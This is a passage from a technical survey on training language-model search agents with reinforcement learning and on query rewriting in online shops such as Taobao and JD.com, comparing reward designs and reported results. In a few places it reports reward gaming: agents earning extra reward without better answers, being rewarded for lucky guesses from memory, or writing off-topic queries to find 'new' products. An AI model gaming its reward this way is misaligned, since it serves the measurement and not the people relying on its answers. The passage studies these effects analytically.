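*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model in two stages. In the first, which uses only 350 questions, an attempt earns 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for correct format, whether or not its answer is right. The second stage uses 8,148 questions and drops the search reward. An attempt then earns the F1 score of its answer and loses 2 points if the format is wrong.

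The first stage addresses a problem that an outcome reward can't fix by itself. If a model never searches, RL has no successful searches to reinforce. When Song's team skipped this stage with a Llama model, the model stopped searching altogether and answered directly. Search-R1 worked without such a stage, perhaps because the Qwen models searched often enough from the beginning.

The choice of answer reward also affected the results in these experiments. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer for a Qwen2.5-7B base model trained with each reward.

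| Reward in the second stage | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 |
| Answer contains the reference | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 |
| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 |

Song and colleagues conclude that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions. But Search-R1 learned well from exact match, and it also did well on two of these three sets without having trained on them. The exact-match run in *R1-Searcher* did nearly as well as the others on HotpotQA and failed on the other two sets, so something may have gone wrong in that run. F1 and the containment check produced similar scores, though training on containment often led to long answers padded with extra information.

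Song's team also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on 4,768 successful attempts by a Qwen model of the same size. RL averaged 60.6% on the three sets, and fine-tuning averaged 50.1%. Examples from a stronger model might have made fine-tuning more competitive. One question asks when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The fine-tuned model guessed from memory that this was George III, searched for *George III death date* and gave the wrong date. The RL model searched for *last king from Britain's House of Hanover*, found William IV, then searched for the date of his death.

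Scores from *R1-Searcher* and *Search-R1* can't be compared directly, because *R1-Searcher* used a different Wikipedia copy, a different retriever and more lenient measures of correctness, and allowed up to eight searches.

### Newer models and a richer way to search

In *Learning to Program Retrievals*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2026) retrained Search-R1 on newer Qwen3 models and tested it on the same seven sets. It averaged 0.469 with four billion parameters and 0.494 with eight billion, compared with 0.279 and 0.317 for one plain search. Search-R1 also slightly outscored AutoRefine, a 2025 agent that refines what it has retrieved as it reasons.

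In Search-R1, the model controls only the words of its query, and the designer fixes the retriever and the number of passages. Kim's team instead had the model write short programs that can search by words or by vectors, merge several result lists, remove duplicates, rerank what remains and print only the best few documents. A program can thus process many documents without filling the model's context (the text it has to read).

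The reward still came mainly from the final answer, which gives little guidance on how to write a good program. The team therefore paused RL at step 200 and took unsuccessful programs from recent attempts. They changed one part of each, for example by adding a reranking step, but kept the queries. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on the variants that retrieved enough evidence.

The full method averaged 0.515 with the 4B model and 0.531 with the 8B model. Most of the gain seems to come from the added tools and the fine-tuning. When the programs could use only the dense retriever, the averages were 0.473 and 0.485, about the same as Search-R1. Search-R1 did not have the reranker, which is a 4B model.

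### Which choices matter when the rest stays fixed

These papers differ in so many details that it is hard to tell what causes an improvement. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) used one code base to rebuild Search-R1 and three methods that also credit individual searches. All four used GRPO, the same 9,000 multi-step training questions and the same 4,125 test questions. The main model was Qwen3-8B. For each test question, the team averaged EM over four attempts.

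They found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which Jin's and Kim's teams also used, lacked 295,331 of the documents that the question sets' creators had marked as evidence. As a result, the retriever could not return all the evidence needed for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, more than a third.

Such questions can do harm, even though GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails. During Search-R1's training, the model answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. In 831 cases every attempt was right, which also leaves nothing to learn. The other 866 groups had both right and wrong answers, so training reinforced the right ones. Many of those were probably guesses from memory, although some other passage may occasionally have contained the answer.

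Zhao's team added the missing documents and trained again. The table gives Search-R1's average EM in percent.

| Training documents | Tested on the original copy | Tested on the completed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Original copy | 36.2 | 43.7 |
| Completed copy | 39.9 | 49.5 |

Training on the completed copy added 5.8 points on the same test. Zhao and colleagues say that this effect is larger than the differences between training methods. That is true for Search-R1 and one other method, since the best and worst of the four methods were 4.9 points apart on the completed copy. The other two gained only two or three points.

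The team then removed the questions with missing evidence and trained on the rest. Search-R1 scored about 46% with either copy. Discarding more than a third of the training questions therefore raised its score by over two points, and the other three methods also improved. The rest of the 5.8-point gain presumably came from having more usable training questions.

The format of a search request mattered about as much. Zhao's team compared Search-R1's tags with Hermes, a JSON-based format that the instruct models had already learned before RL began. With Search-R1's reward, Qwen3-8B scored 49.5% with Hermes and 42.4% with the tags, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.2% and 39.6%. A Qwen2.5 base model failed completely with Hermes because it couldn't write valid JSON, but it scored 45.5% with the simpler tags. Search-R1's original results for instruct models may therefore understate how well these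 models can perform.

#### Limits on searching, batch size and data

Zhao's team found that Search-R1 scored 49.5% when trained and tested with a search limit of 4 turns, but 43.3% with a limit of 32. Raising the limit only at test time improved the score by at most 0.3 points.

The limit during training changed how often the agent searched. With a limit of 4 it averaged 1.7 searches per question, and with a limit of 32 it averaged 5.4. An agent trained with a limit of 8 averaged four searches. Cutting that agent's limit to 4 for testing lowered its score from 44.3% to 21.0%, probably because it often ran out of turns before it could answer.

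With Qwen3-8B, Search-R1's score fell from 49.5% to 43.1% as the batch size grew from 32 to 512 questions. The model attempted every question in a batch, and the team then updated it on 16 questions at a time. A batch of 32 therefore allowed two updates before the model made fresh attempts, while a batch of 512 allowed 32. Later updates in a batch used attempts by an earlier version of the model.

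Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed no such pattern, scoring 39.6, 44.9, 44.9, 40.5 and 39.5 with batch sizes of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. The scores differ by more than five points, although Zhao and colleagues describe this model as relatively stable. Some of that difference is probably variation between training runs. Averaging four attempts per test question doesn't remove this variation, so a difference of two or three points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

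Training on more distinct questions made runs more stable but didn't improve their best scores. The team kept the total amount of training roughly constant, using 9,000 questions five times, 15,000 three times or 45,000 once. With each of the two smaller sets, at least one method collapsed late in training. The best saved copies of the model scored about the same with all three sets, and most came from the first half of the run. Choosing when to stop training may therefore matter as much as choosing the method.

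#### Does the trained agent write better queries?

Zhao's team examined the individual searches for a sample of 2,000 questions. At each step, they gave the untrained model the trained agent's search history and asked it for the next query. Search-R1's queries found 37.2% of the supporting documents, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model's. By this measure, training had improved the answers without improving the queries.

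Training taught Search-R1 to retrieve new documents. Only 4.2% of the documents its queries returned had already appeared in an earlier search, against 7.9% for the untrained model. This may partly explain its lower recall. If a supporting document counts again each time a query returns it, a query that repeats an earlier search will score better than one that explores. The measurement also doesn't assess whether the agent stops searching at the right time.

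All these experiments used local copies of Wikipedia, because web searches for about 100 training runs would have cost too much. The conclusions may not carry over to the open web, where the retriever is better in some ways and the documents are messier.

### Harder training questions

Most questions in these sets need few searches. *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash needs an average of 1.3 searches for Natural Questions, 2.1 for HotpotQA and 2.7 for MuSiQue. An agent trained on such questions has little reason to learn to search many times for one answer.

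Xu's team generated harder questions automatically. One copy of Gemini reads a random Wikipedia document, searches for related facts, and writes a question and answer meant to need three to seven searches. Another copy tries to answer the question four times. If it never gets the intended answer, the question may be faulty, and if it finds the answer in too few searches, the question is too easy. In either case, the first copy reads the record of the attempts and writes a new version.

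On the first try, 18% of the questions were both correct and hard enough. After three rounds of feedback, this rose to 50%, and correct questions took an average of 4.9 searches.

The team then trained Qwen models with Search-R1's method, changing only the questions. The table shows the percentage of the 7B model's answers that a judge model accepted. FRAMES is a small set of questions written by people.

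| Training questions | *SAGE* test questions | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 29.1 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| MuSiQue | 29.6 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| *SAGE* | 38.1 | 22.3 | 32.3 |

The first column of results favours the *SAGE* model because the same pipeline generated its training and test questions. The gain on FRAMES is more convincing, although it is about 18 questions out of 300. On MuSiQue, the *SAGE* model beat the one trained on MuSiQue by only two questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without this training, scored 58.1% on the *SAGE* questions, so better data did not make up for the small model's other weaknesses.

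### What companies disclose about their own agents

Several members of Jin's and Xu's teams work at Google, and Kim did his research at Meta. But they trained open Qwen models on copies of Wikipedia, so outsiders can't learn from their papers how either company trains its own search products.

OpenAI's deep research is a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes reports. According to its 2025 system card, a document about the model's safety, OpenAI trained the model with RL on browsing tasks. Some tasks had known answers and others came with scoring guides, and a grading model scored each response against them. The reward still depends on the final result, but it covers long reports as well as short answers.

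The system card does not give the number of tasks, the limit on searches or any ablation results. It also does not give the share of tasks that the model could complete from memory, which would show how often the model was rewarded for guessing.

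## Does it help to reward the individual searches as well as the answer?

An outcome reward gives one number to a whole attempt, however many searches the attempt contains. Suppose a search agent has to find out which university the designer of the Kelver Bridge attended. The bridge is invented, and so are these three searches:

1. *Kelver Bridge designer* returns a page that names her as Ada Morrow.
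2. *who designed the Kelver Bridge* returns the same three passages again.
3. *Ada Morrow engineer education* returns a biography that gives the university.

The agent answers correctly and earns a reward of 1. Under GRPO, every token it wrote receives the same advantage, so training reinforces the useless second query as strongly as the other two. If the agent had misread the biography and named the wrong university, training would have discouraged all three queries, including the two good ones.

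Working out which actions deserve the reward is called the credit-assignment problem. Repetition partly solves it, because over thousands of attempts good queries appear more often in successes than in failures. Training therefore makes good queries more likely overall, while useless ones gain little. But each of those attempts requires running real searches.

A single query can determine whether an attempt succeeds. *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to name the star of *An Annapolis Story* who was born on 15 February 1914. Its candidate is Kevin McCarthy, but the query *birthdate of Kevin McCarthy* returns an American politician born in 1965, and the agent gives up. The query *Actor Kevin McCarthy birth date* returns the right man.

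Weak queries are also common. *QREF* used a judge model to examine 300 attempts by WebSailor, a 32-billion-parameter agent, at questions from BrowseComp, a test of hard web browsing. The agent sends queries in batches, and the judge found a fault in 47% of the 1,992 batches. Some left out a constraint that the agent had already worked out, some were too vague, and some repeated one query in different words. The agent answered correctly in 11 of the 41 attempts with no faulty batch (27%) and in 16 of the other 259 (6%). The bad queries may not have caused all of that difference, because harder questions take more searches and so give more chances for a fault.

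### Ways to score a single search

A process reward scores an intermediate step, here a search. StepSearch, a 2025 method built on PPO, uses reference documents that contain the facts each part of the question requires:

search reward = information gain − redundancy penalty

The gain measures how much closer this search's results come to each reference document than any earlier results did, averaged over the documents. The penalty is the share of the returned passages that earlier searches had already returned. The bridge question has two reference documents, one on the designer and one on her education. If each good search finds its document exactly and returns only new passages, the three searches score about +0.5, −1 and +0.5. StepSearch gives each search its own score, so the second query no longer gets the same credit as the other two.

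Few question sets come with reference documents for every step. An information-gain reward can instead ask whether the results cover the reference answer. Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, use one to train an agent for conversations:

reward = answer score + 0.5 × (information gain + action score)

For a short reference answer, the gain is answer hit, which is 1 if the passages contain the answer and 0 otherwise. For a long one, the gain is the F1 overlap between the passages and the answer. The action score rewards the agent for asking a clarifying question or declining to answer when the conversation calls for it.

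Only the best search in an attempt counts towards the gain, and the whole attempt shares the reward, so the useless second query in the bridge example would get as much credit as the others. The reward does distinguish a failed attempt that found the answer from one that never came close to it.

When Mo's team removed the information-gain reward, the NDCG@3 of the seven-billion-parameter agent's searches fell by 2 to 7 points on four sets of conversations. On CORAL, a set with long reference answers, the F1 of the agent's answers fell from 28.9 to 14.8. A judge model's score fell only from 46.8 to 44.7, so much of the drop in F1 may reflect shorter or differently worded answers.

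A method called IGPO does not look for the answer's text. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the reward is the change in the probability that the model itself gives to the correct answer:

search reward = log P(reference answer, after the search) − log P(reference answer, before it)

If a search raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.4, it earns log 4, or about 1.39. A search that gives the model no new information earns about 0. The measure is only as accurate as the model's own probabilities.

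#### SmartSearch

Wen and colleagues give each query a score of 1 or 0. To earn 1, it has to pass two checks. A program counts how many of the returned documents had already appeared and fails the query if there are too many. A small language model then reads the question, the reference answer and the attempt so far. It decides whether the search was necessary and whether its results contained what the agent was looking for. The number of good and weak queries changes the reward for the attempt:

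right answer: reward = max(1 − γ × weak queries, a floor)

wrong answer: reward = min(γ × good queries, a ceiling)

There is also a small format reward. If γ were 0.1, the attempt at the bridge question would earn 0.9, or 0.2 if the agent had misread the biography.

These rewards still go to the attempt as a whole, so SmartSearch also rewrites queries that score 0. The small model writes the new query using a written explanation of what was wrong, and the agent continues from it. The GRPO group then contains attempts that are identical up to that query, so any difference in their rewards comes from the rewritten query and what followed it.

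The resulting three-billion-parameter agent averaged 37.5% exact match over four question sets, compared with 30.1% for StepSearch and 24.5% for Search-R1. Wen's team calls StepSearch's query scoring ineffective, although StepSearch came second in this comparison.

Nearly half of SmartSearch's lead over StepSearch comes from training before RL, first on example attempts and then on pairs of better and worse attempts. The agent scored 33.5% after this training. Ordinary GRPO, without process rewards or rewritten queries, raised the score to 34.8%, while the full method raised it to 37.5%. The 2.7-point gap between them is modest, and one of those points comes from Bamboogle, where the full method answered five more questions correctly.

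#### QREF

*QREF* leaves the agent frozen and trains a separate model to rewrite its queries. During training, the search engine runs both the agent's own queries and the rewritten ones. Each training example lists the entities, such as people or places, that the search should turn up, and a query finds an entity if at least three of its first ten results mention it. The reward is

(1.0 × recovered + 0.1 × kept − 0.8 × lost − 0.2 × missed) ÷ number of expected entities

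An entity is recovered if only the rewritten queries find it, lost if only the agent's own queries find it, kept if both do, and missed if neither does.

Suppose a step calls for four entities and the agent's queries find one. If the rewritten queries find that one and two more, the reward is (2 + 0.1 − 0.2) ÷ 4, or about 0.48. Copying the agent's queries would earn −0.125. The reward is −1 if a program cannot parse the output, or if the batch's score is negative and at least half of its queries return nothing.

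Every search is a separate training example here, so there is no shared reward to divide among searches. However, each search has to run twice, and someone has to list the expected entities.

On BrowseComp, WebSailor answered 10.8% of the questions correctly with its own queries, 15.6% with a rewriter trained by SFT, and 17.6% with the rewriter after RL. The RL rewriter beat the SFT rewriter in seven of eight combinations of agent and question set. These scores were obtained with a filter that removes irrelevant results. Without it, WebSailor reached only 12.9% with the RL rewriter. GPT-5.2, which wrote the SFT examples, beat the RL rewriter in seven of the eight combinations when it rewrote the queries itself, partly because it sent many more queries.

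### Which words should get the credit?

These methods differ in what they score and in which tokens receive the credit. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the two choices separately in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They built 14,000 training questions from facts in Wikipedia, so they knew which passages each part of a question required. For example, to find which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to, the agent has to identify the monarch, then his father, then the dynasty.

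The team compared three signals:

- Coverage is the share of the question's parts for which the agent has retrieved all the required passages.
- Strict coverage counts a part only when the agent has also retrieved the evidence for the parts it depends on.
- Answer match is answer hit, counted over all the searches so far.

In the Burmese example, a search found the monarch, Naratheinkha, and a passage that places Narathu in the Pagan dynasty. It found nothing to show that Narathu was the monarch's father. Coverage is therefore 2/3 and strict coverage 1/3. Each search earns only what it adds:

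search score = max(0, coverage now − highest coverage before)

Huang's team paid these scores out in two ways. The first adds a quarter of their sum to the answer's F1, and GRPO gives the whole attempt one advantage as usual. The second leaves the outcome advantage alone and adds credit to the words of the query that earned it:

advantage of a query token = outcome advantage + 0.5 × credit for that search

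Each search is credited by comparison with the searches made at the same step in other attempts at the question, so a below-average search gets negative credit. The full formula also scales the credit by the length of the search call and spreads it over the query's tokens.

The table gives average F1 over seven question sets for a four-billion-parameter agent. The same agent scored 51.25 when training rewarded only the answer.

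| Signal | Bonus for the whole attempt | Credit for the query's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Strict coverage | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

Every version beat the answer-only agent, but gains of one or two points could easily be luck, and the team had used the same question sets to guide its design. The 3.1-point gain for coverage with query credit is more believable because it was largest on multi-step questions, where credit is hardest to assign. F1 rose from 46.3 to 51.1 on those questions and from 56.7 to 57.9 on one-step questions.

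Huang and colleagues also ran a control in which they shuffled the credits among different attempts' searches at the same step, so the total stayed the same but most of it went to the wrong queries. The coverage agent's score fell to 52.22, and the answer-match agent's to 50.39, below the agent trained on the answer alone. Evidently, the credit has to go to the query that earned it to help.

The trained agent got better at finding evidence but apparently not at using it. On 1,200 further questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, with almost no increase in searches. The agent still retrieved all the required evidence for only 167 of the questions, up from 142. At any given level of coverage, its answers were no better than those of the answer-only agent.

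### The comparison that favours rewarding the answer

Zhao and colleagues are more sceptical of process rewards. They compared Search-R1, which rewards only the answer, with IGPO, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, none of which needs reference documents. GiGPO compares what the agent did next after different attempts had reached a similar state. Tree-GRPO branches an attempt partway through and compares the branches.

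The table gives average exact match, in percent, using the completed copy of Wikipedia. Hermes is the search format the instruct models could already use, and the tags come from Search-R1.

| Model and search format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
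| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

Search-R1 came first in three of the five rows, but its average over all five is 44.4, the same as GiGPO's. The results are therefore better evidence that process rewards are unnecessary than that they do harm. The exception is IGPO with the base model, which scored 29.7 and searched only once per question. Zhao's team thinks that a weak model's probabilities are too unreliable to show whether a search helped.

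Each method also changed how the agent searched. GiGPO was the only one of the four whose queries found more of the supporting documents than queries the untrained model wrote from the same search history (49.6% against 40.0%). But its agent also searched least, 1.7 times per question. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to GiGPO giving more credit to actions near the end of an attempt, which favours short attempts. IGPO rewards every search, and its agent made three per question, with 40% of the documents repeating earlier results.

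The two comparisons may conflict less than their conclusions do. Huang's team got its best result from a signal that identifies exactly which passages matter, whereas the methods in the table infer a search's value from the final answer or the model's probabilities. Answer match, which needs no reference passages, produced a smaller gain. The two teams used different models and training questions, and neither tested the other's methods. An earlier study by Jin's team also reported only limited gains from rewarding retrieval.

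The results also depend on which documents are searched. When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested on the original, incomplete copy of Wikipedia, the four methods scored almost the same and Search-R1 dropped to third place. Wen's team compared SmartSearch with other methods on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so that comparison may understate what rewarding the answer alone can achieve.

### Questions on which every attempt scores the same

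Process rewards can also help with blank groups, in which every attempt earns the same outcome reward. Huang's team sampled 768 groups from early in training and found 332 tied, including 183 in which every answer scored 0. A bonus for strict coverage separated the attempts in only 63 of the 332 tied groups, and a bonus for answer match did so in 49, because attempts that tie on the answer have usually tied on retrieval as well.

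When all attempts in a group get the same answer reward, a small bonus has as much effect as a large one, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the bonus's weight. For example, if four failed attempts have coverage of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1 whether the weight is 0.25 or 0.01.

Ties in answer scores explain little of the benefit from coverage, though. When Huang and colleagues gave query credit only in tied groups, F1 rose by 0.8 points over rewarding the answer alone. When they gave it only in groups with differing answer scores, where the outcome reward already provided a training signal, F1 rose by 2.8 points, close to the 3.1 gained by giving it in all groups.

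Recycling, the method from Coelho and colleagues that returns tied questions to the pool, keeps the outcome reward and changes which questions the agent sees again. Every question starts with a weight of 1, and the chance of drawing it is proportional to its weight. After each round,

new weight = 0 if the question's group contributed to the update, 1 otherwise

Ordinary GRPO sets the weight to 0 after any tie, so a tied question is used up and the model learns nothing from it. DAPO, a method first used for mathematics, keeps drawing questions until it has enough mixed groups and discards the tied ones, with no limit on the compute this takes. GRESO saves that compute by skipping questions that were tied on the previous pass, because in mathematics such questions tend to stay tied.

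Search questions seem to change more. In one run by Coelho's team, about 20% of the 10,000 questions in the pool were tied at some point and later produced a mixed group.

When the documents are incomplete, recycling could reinforce lucky guesses, because a question whose evidence is missing stays in the pool until a guess produces a mixed group. That should be rare in these experiments, because Coelho and colleagues generated their questions from the same web snapshot that the agent searched. A question that the agent never solves also uses up searches each time it is recycled. For these questions, DAVID-GRPO cuts off the best failed attempt after the last search that found valid evidence and lets the agent continue from there.

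### The case for rewarding only the answer

An outcome reward needs only a reference answer. StepSearch and coverage rewards also require knowing which documents are the right ones, and SmartSearch needs a second model to judge every query. Each added reward also brings weights to tune and lets the agent earn more reward without answering any better. Some methods limit the latter problem by scaling a search's credit by the answer's advantage, but then searches get no credit when all the answers in a group score the same.

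The main argument for rewarding individual searches is that an outcome reward does not discourage wasteful ones. Coelho and colleagues cite work arguing that agents trained with only an outcome reward on long tasks learn to send repetitive queries. In the comparison by Zhao's team, however, Search-R1, which uses an outcome reward, repeated queries least. The agents in that comparison and in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* could make at most four searches. Neither comparison includes attempts with, say, fifty searches, where credit for the answer must be divided among far more of them.

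A model can also learn to search well from the examples it is trained on before RL. Coelho and colleagues' method, BehaviorPrime, selects example attempts that show good search habits, which they argue reduces the need for process rewards. Results from the first training stage of SmartSearch give this some support. Wen and colleagues dropped every example that contained a weak query, which left 60% of the data, and average exact match rose from 28.7% to 31.7%. This gain was slightly larger than the combined gain from process rewards and rewritten queries during RL.

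## How do online shops train query rewriting on clicks and purchases?

On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, a shopper who wants a kit to assemble at home might search for "self-building blind box". Sellers describe such products as "DIY", so a search engine that matches words finds few of them. If the engine also searches for "DIY blind box", it finds products that the original query missed. *Large Language Model based Long-tail Query Rewriting in Taobao Search* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain why a shop rewrites queries.

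Rare queries need rewriting most, but they provide the least data for training a rewriter. Taobao's previous rewriter, CLE-QR, could only choose among queries already in the search system, most of them popular. A general-purpose language model can rewrite any query, but often does so badly. In *OptAgent* (Handa, Blincoe and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 1,000 real queries from the marketplace Etsy. Simulated shoppers gave the results of the rewrites an average score of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for the results of the original queries. *RL-based Query Rewriting with Distilled LLM for online E-Commerce Systems* gives the example of "i love you through and through board book", a query that names a particular children's book. A Llama model that hadn't been trained for rewriting replaced the title with a long description of board books that express affection.

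The other constraint is speed. The results page has to appear almost at once, and a large model takes too long to rewrite the query.

### What shops measure

Shops judge a rewriter by what shoppers do, mainly with three numbers:

- Click-through rate is the share of searches, or of shoppers, that lead to a click.
- Conversion rate is the share that lead to a purchase.
- Gross merchandise value (GMV) is the total price of the goods sold.

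A rewrite with a higher conversion rate can have a lower gross merchandise value (GMV). Suppose 100 shoppers search for running shoes. With rewrite A, five of them buy a $40 pair, and with rewrite B, three buy a $90 pair. A has the higher conversion rate, 5% against 3%, but B has the higher GMV, $270 against $200.

To find out whether a new rewriter changes these numbers, a shop runs an A/B test. It assigns shoppers at random to the old system or the new one and compares the two groups over the same days. *PageLLM* (2025), which optimises whole results pages and not queries, was tested this way on over ten million people. Half the traffic went to the new system for more than a week, split by user ID so that each person stayed on one version. GMV rose by 0.44%, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred if the new system had no effect. Gains in live tests are often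 this small, so a test needs many shoppers to detect them.

### From search logs to a live rewriter

Most shops follow roughly the same steps.

1. They collect pairs of queries and rewrites from their logs. Taobao started with about 20 million records of its old rewriter's output and kept 419,806 pairs, after checking that each rewrite was relevant and found additional products. JD.com kept a rewrite only if it retrieved something that shoppers had clicked after the original query.
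2. They fine-tune a language model on these pairs. Peng's team added 155,662 rewrites from human annotators and 150,000 examples of related tasks, such as predicting the title of the product that a shopper wanted.
3. The model writes several rewrites per query, and an offline copy of the search engine runs them. A program scores the products that come back. Some companies instead use a model that predicts human ratings or shoppers' behaviour.
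4. They train the model to prefer the rewrites that scored well, with RL or with preference training such as DPO.
5. They make the system fast enough for live use. Either the large model writes rewrites in advance and the shop stores them, or the shop distils the model, which means training a small model to imitate it.
6. They run an A/B test against the old rewriter.

### BEQUE: rare queries on Taobao

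BEQUE is the system that Peng and colleagues built for Taobao, starting from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. It gives each rewrite three scores offline:

relevance = share of the rewrite's products that are relevant to the original query

increment = relevant good products found by the query and rewrite together ÷ those found by the query alone

hit rate = products bought outside search that the query or rewrite retrieves ÷ relevant products bought outside search

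Taobao judges relevance with its own model, and "good" products come from a list that its search team maintains. The formula for increment can't give a value below 100%, but many of the reported values are lower, so they probably include only the added share.

Hit rate relies on purchases that shoppers made on Taobao outside search. If someone bought a relevant product without finding it through search, the original query may have failed to retrieve it, and a rewrite that retrieves it would correct that failure.

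For the alignment step, the model wrote five rewrites for each of 10,000 queries. Peng's team ranked them by one of the scores and trained with preference rank optimisation (PRO), which extends pairwise preference training to a ranked list. For one pair, the quantity to raise is

P(better one preferred) = exp(*s*₁) / ( exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) )

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the model's own log-probabilities for the better and the worse rewrite, adjusted for length. If these are −1.2 and −0.8, the probability is 0.40, so the model still favours the worse rewrite and training corrects it. PRO corrects more strongly when the offline scores are further apart.

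The table gives results on 14,981 test queries, half of them chosen because they were rare. All figures are percentages.

| Rewriter | Relevance | Increment | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLE-QR, the old system | 69.6 | 90.0 | 12.95 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on unfiltered pairs | 61.4 | 109.6 | 14.58 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on filtered pairs and extra tasks | 62.6 | 133.2 | 15.63 |
| RL rewarded for relevance | 70.0 | 45.1 | 12.42 |
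| RL rewarded for increment | 42.5 | 75.9 | 14.22 |
| RL rewarded for hit rate | 49.6 | 162.8 | 15.75 |
| BEQUE, ranked by relevance | 62.3 | 164.0 | 16.43 |
| BEQUE, ranked by increment | 57.7 | 198.7 | 17.27 |

In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the RL run rewarded for increment ended with a lower increment than plain fine-tuning. They conclude that RL can introduce bias, because their RL version learned from a reward model that may have imitated the search engine poorly. The result suggests a problem with the reward model or the run, but it gives little evidence about RL that takes its scores directly from a search engine.

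BEQUE found far more products than the old system, but a smaller share of them were relevant. The drop was largest on the queries that rewriting should help most, those for which under 10% of the results were relevant. On these queries, 2.4% of the products retrieved by BEQUE ranked by increment were relevant, compared with 10.0% for CLE-QR. Taobao can tolerate this because a separate ranking system orders the merged products before shoppers see them. If that system works well, a rewrite that retrieves one relevant product and forty irrelevant ones is still useful.

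The live test lasted 14 days and compared BEQUE with CLE-QR. The last column is the change in GMV divided by the change in transactions, which shows how much the average transaction's value changed.

| Queries counted | GMV | Transactions | Visitors | Value per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.40% | +0.34% | +0.33% | +0.1% |
| With a stored rewrite | +2.96% | +1.36% | +1.22% | +1.6% |
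| Rare, with a stored rewrite | +1.57% | +2.52% | +2.32% | −0.9% |
| Few results, with a stored rewrite | +18.66% | +5.90% | +6.25% | +12.0% |

BEQUE had stored rewrites for about 27% of page views, so most searches ran as before. Where it had a rewrite, more than half of the GMV gain came from more expensive or larger purchases, and the rest came from additional purchases. For rare queries, the gain came entirely from additional purchases, which suggests that shoppers found things they had previously missed. Peng's team disregards the GMV changes for the smallest groups because those groups account for such a small share of sales, and a few expensive orders could easily produce the 18.66% change. They report no significance tests for any of these figures.

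### JD.com: making the model predict its own relevance

Dai and colleagues argue that a shop can't leave irrelevant products for its ranking system to handle. Rewrites share limited retrieval capacity with the shop's other ways of finding products, so irrelevant products retrieved by a rewrite take the place of better ones.

Their GRPO reward combines relevance, newly found products and clicks, as described earlier. They added a relevance tag. After each rewrite, the model writes 1 if it expects the retrieved products to be relevant to the original query and 0 if not. The total is

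reward = rewrite reward × tag reward

where the tag reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A rewrite that would earn 3 points but retrieves irrelevant products keeps its 3 points if the model tagged it 0, and gets nothing if the model tagged it 1. Training therefore doesn't stop the model from writing risky rewrites, but it does teach the model to label them. JD then discards the rewrites tagged 0 and keeps the best three of the rest. For "Xiaomi pad", the model wrote "tablet" and tagged it 0, since shoppers who name a brand probably don't want every tablet in the shop.

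The table shows how each reward affected an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recall is the share of clicked products that the rewrites retrieve. Both columns are percentages.

| Training | Recall | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 63.7 | 72.3 |
| DPO | 63.9 | 72.6 |
| PPO | 65.9 | 70.0 |
| GRPO, clicks only | 64.0 | 74.2 |
| GRPO, new products only | 47.2 | 34.0 |
| GRPO, relevance only | 34.1 | 84.2 |
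| GRPO, full reward without the tag | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| GRPO, full reward with the tag | 67.9 | 69.7 |

Rewarding the model only for finding new products teaches it to write off-topic queries, since irrelevant products are nearly always new. Rewarding only relevance makes its queries so conservative that they find about half as many of the clicked products. Rewarding only clicks improved both measures slightly, probably because a product that shoppers clicked after the original query is usually relevant to it.

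With the tag, RL lowered relevance by 2.7 points instead of 8.2, but the finished model still scored lower than the fine-tuned model it started from. According to the paper's summary, the system makes search results more relevant, but these figures don't show that. Human annotators also disagreed with nearly one tag in five.

In a seven-day test on 10% of JD's traffic, the new rewriter raised the conversion rate by 0.181%, the click-through rate by 0.082% and the value per visitor by 0.106%, compared with the previous rewriter. The live test did not measure relevance. The value per visitor rose by 0.24% for popular queries, 0.43% for moderately popular ones and 0.49% for rare ones. The overall gain is smaller than the gain in any group, which can happen when the same person makes searches of all three kinds. It may also be noise, and Dai's team doesn't report a significance test.

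### CLOVER: human ratings as the reward in search advertising

Search engines have a similar problem with advertisements. Advertisers bid on keywords, and someone who types "accommodations in london" should also see ads from a hotel that bid on "lodging in london uk". *Diversity driven Query Rewriting in Search Advertising* (Mohankumar, Begwani and Singh, 2021) describes CLOVER, a system for Microsoft's Bing that rewrites each query into keywords that advertisers have bid on.

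It does not use clicks as the reward. Annotators rated 75,000 rewrites from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the team trained an evaluation model to predict whether a rewrite would get at least a 3. The reward is

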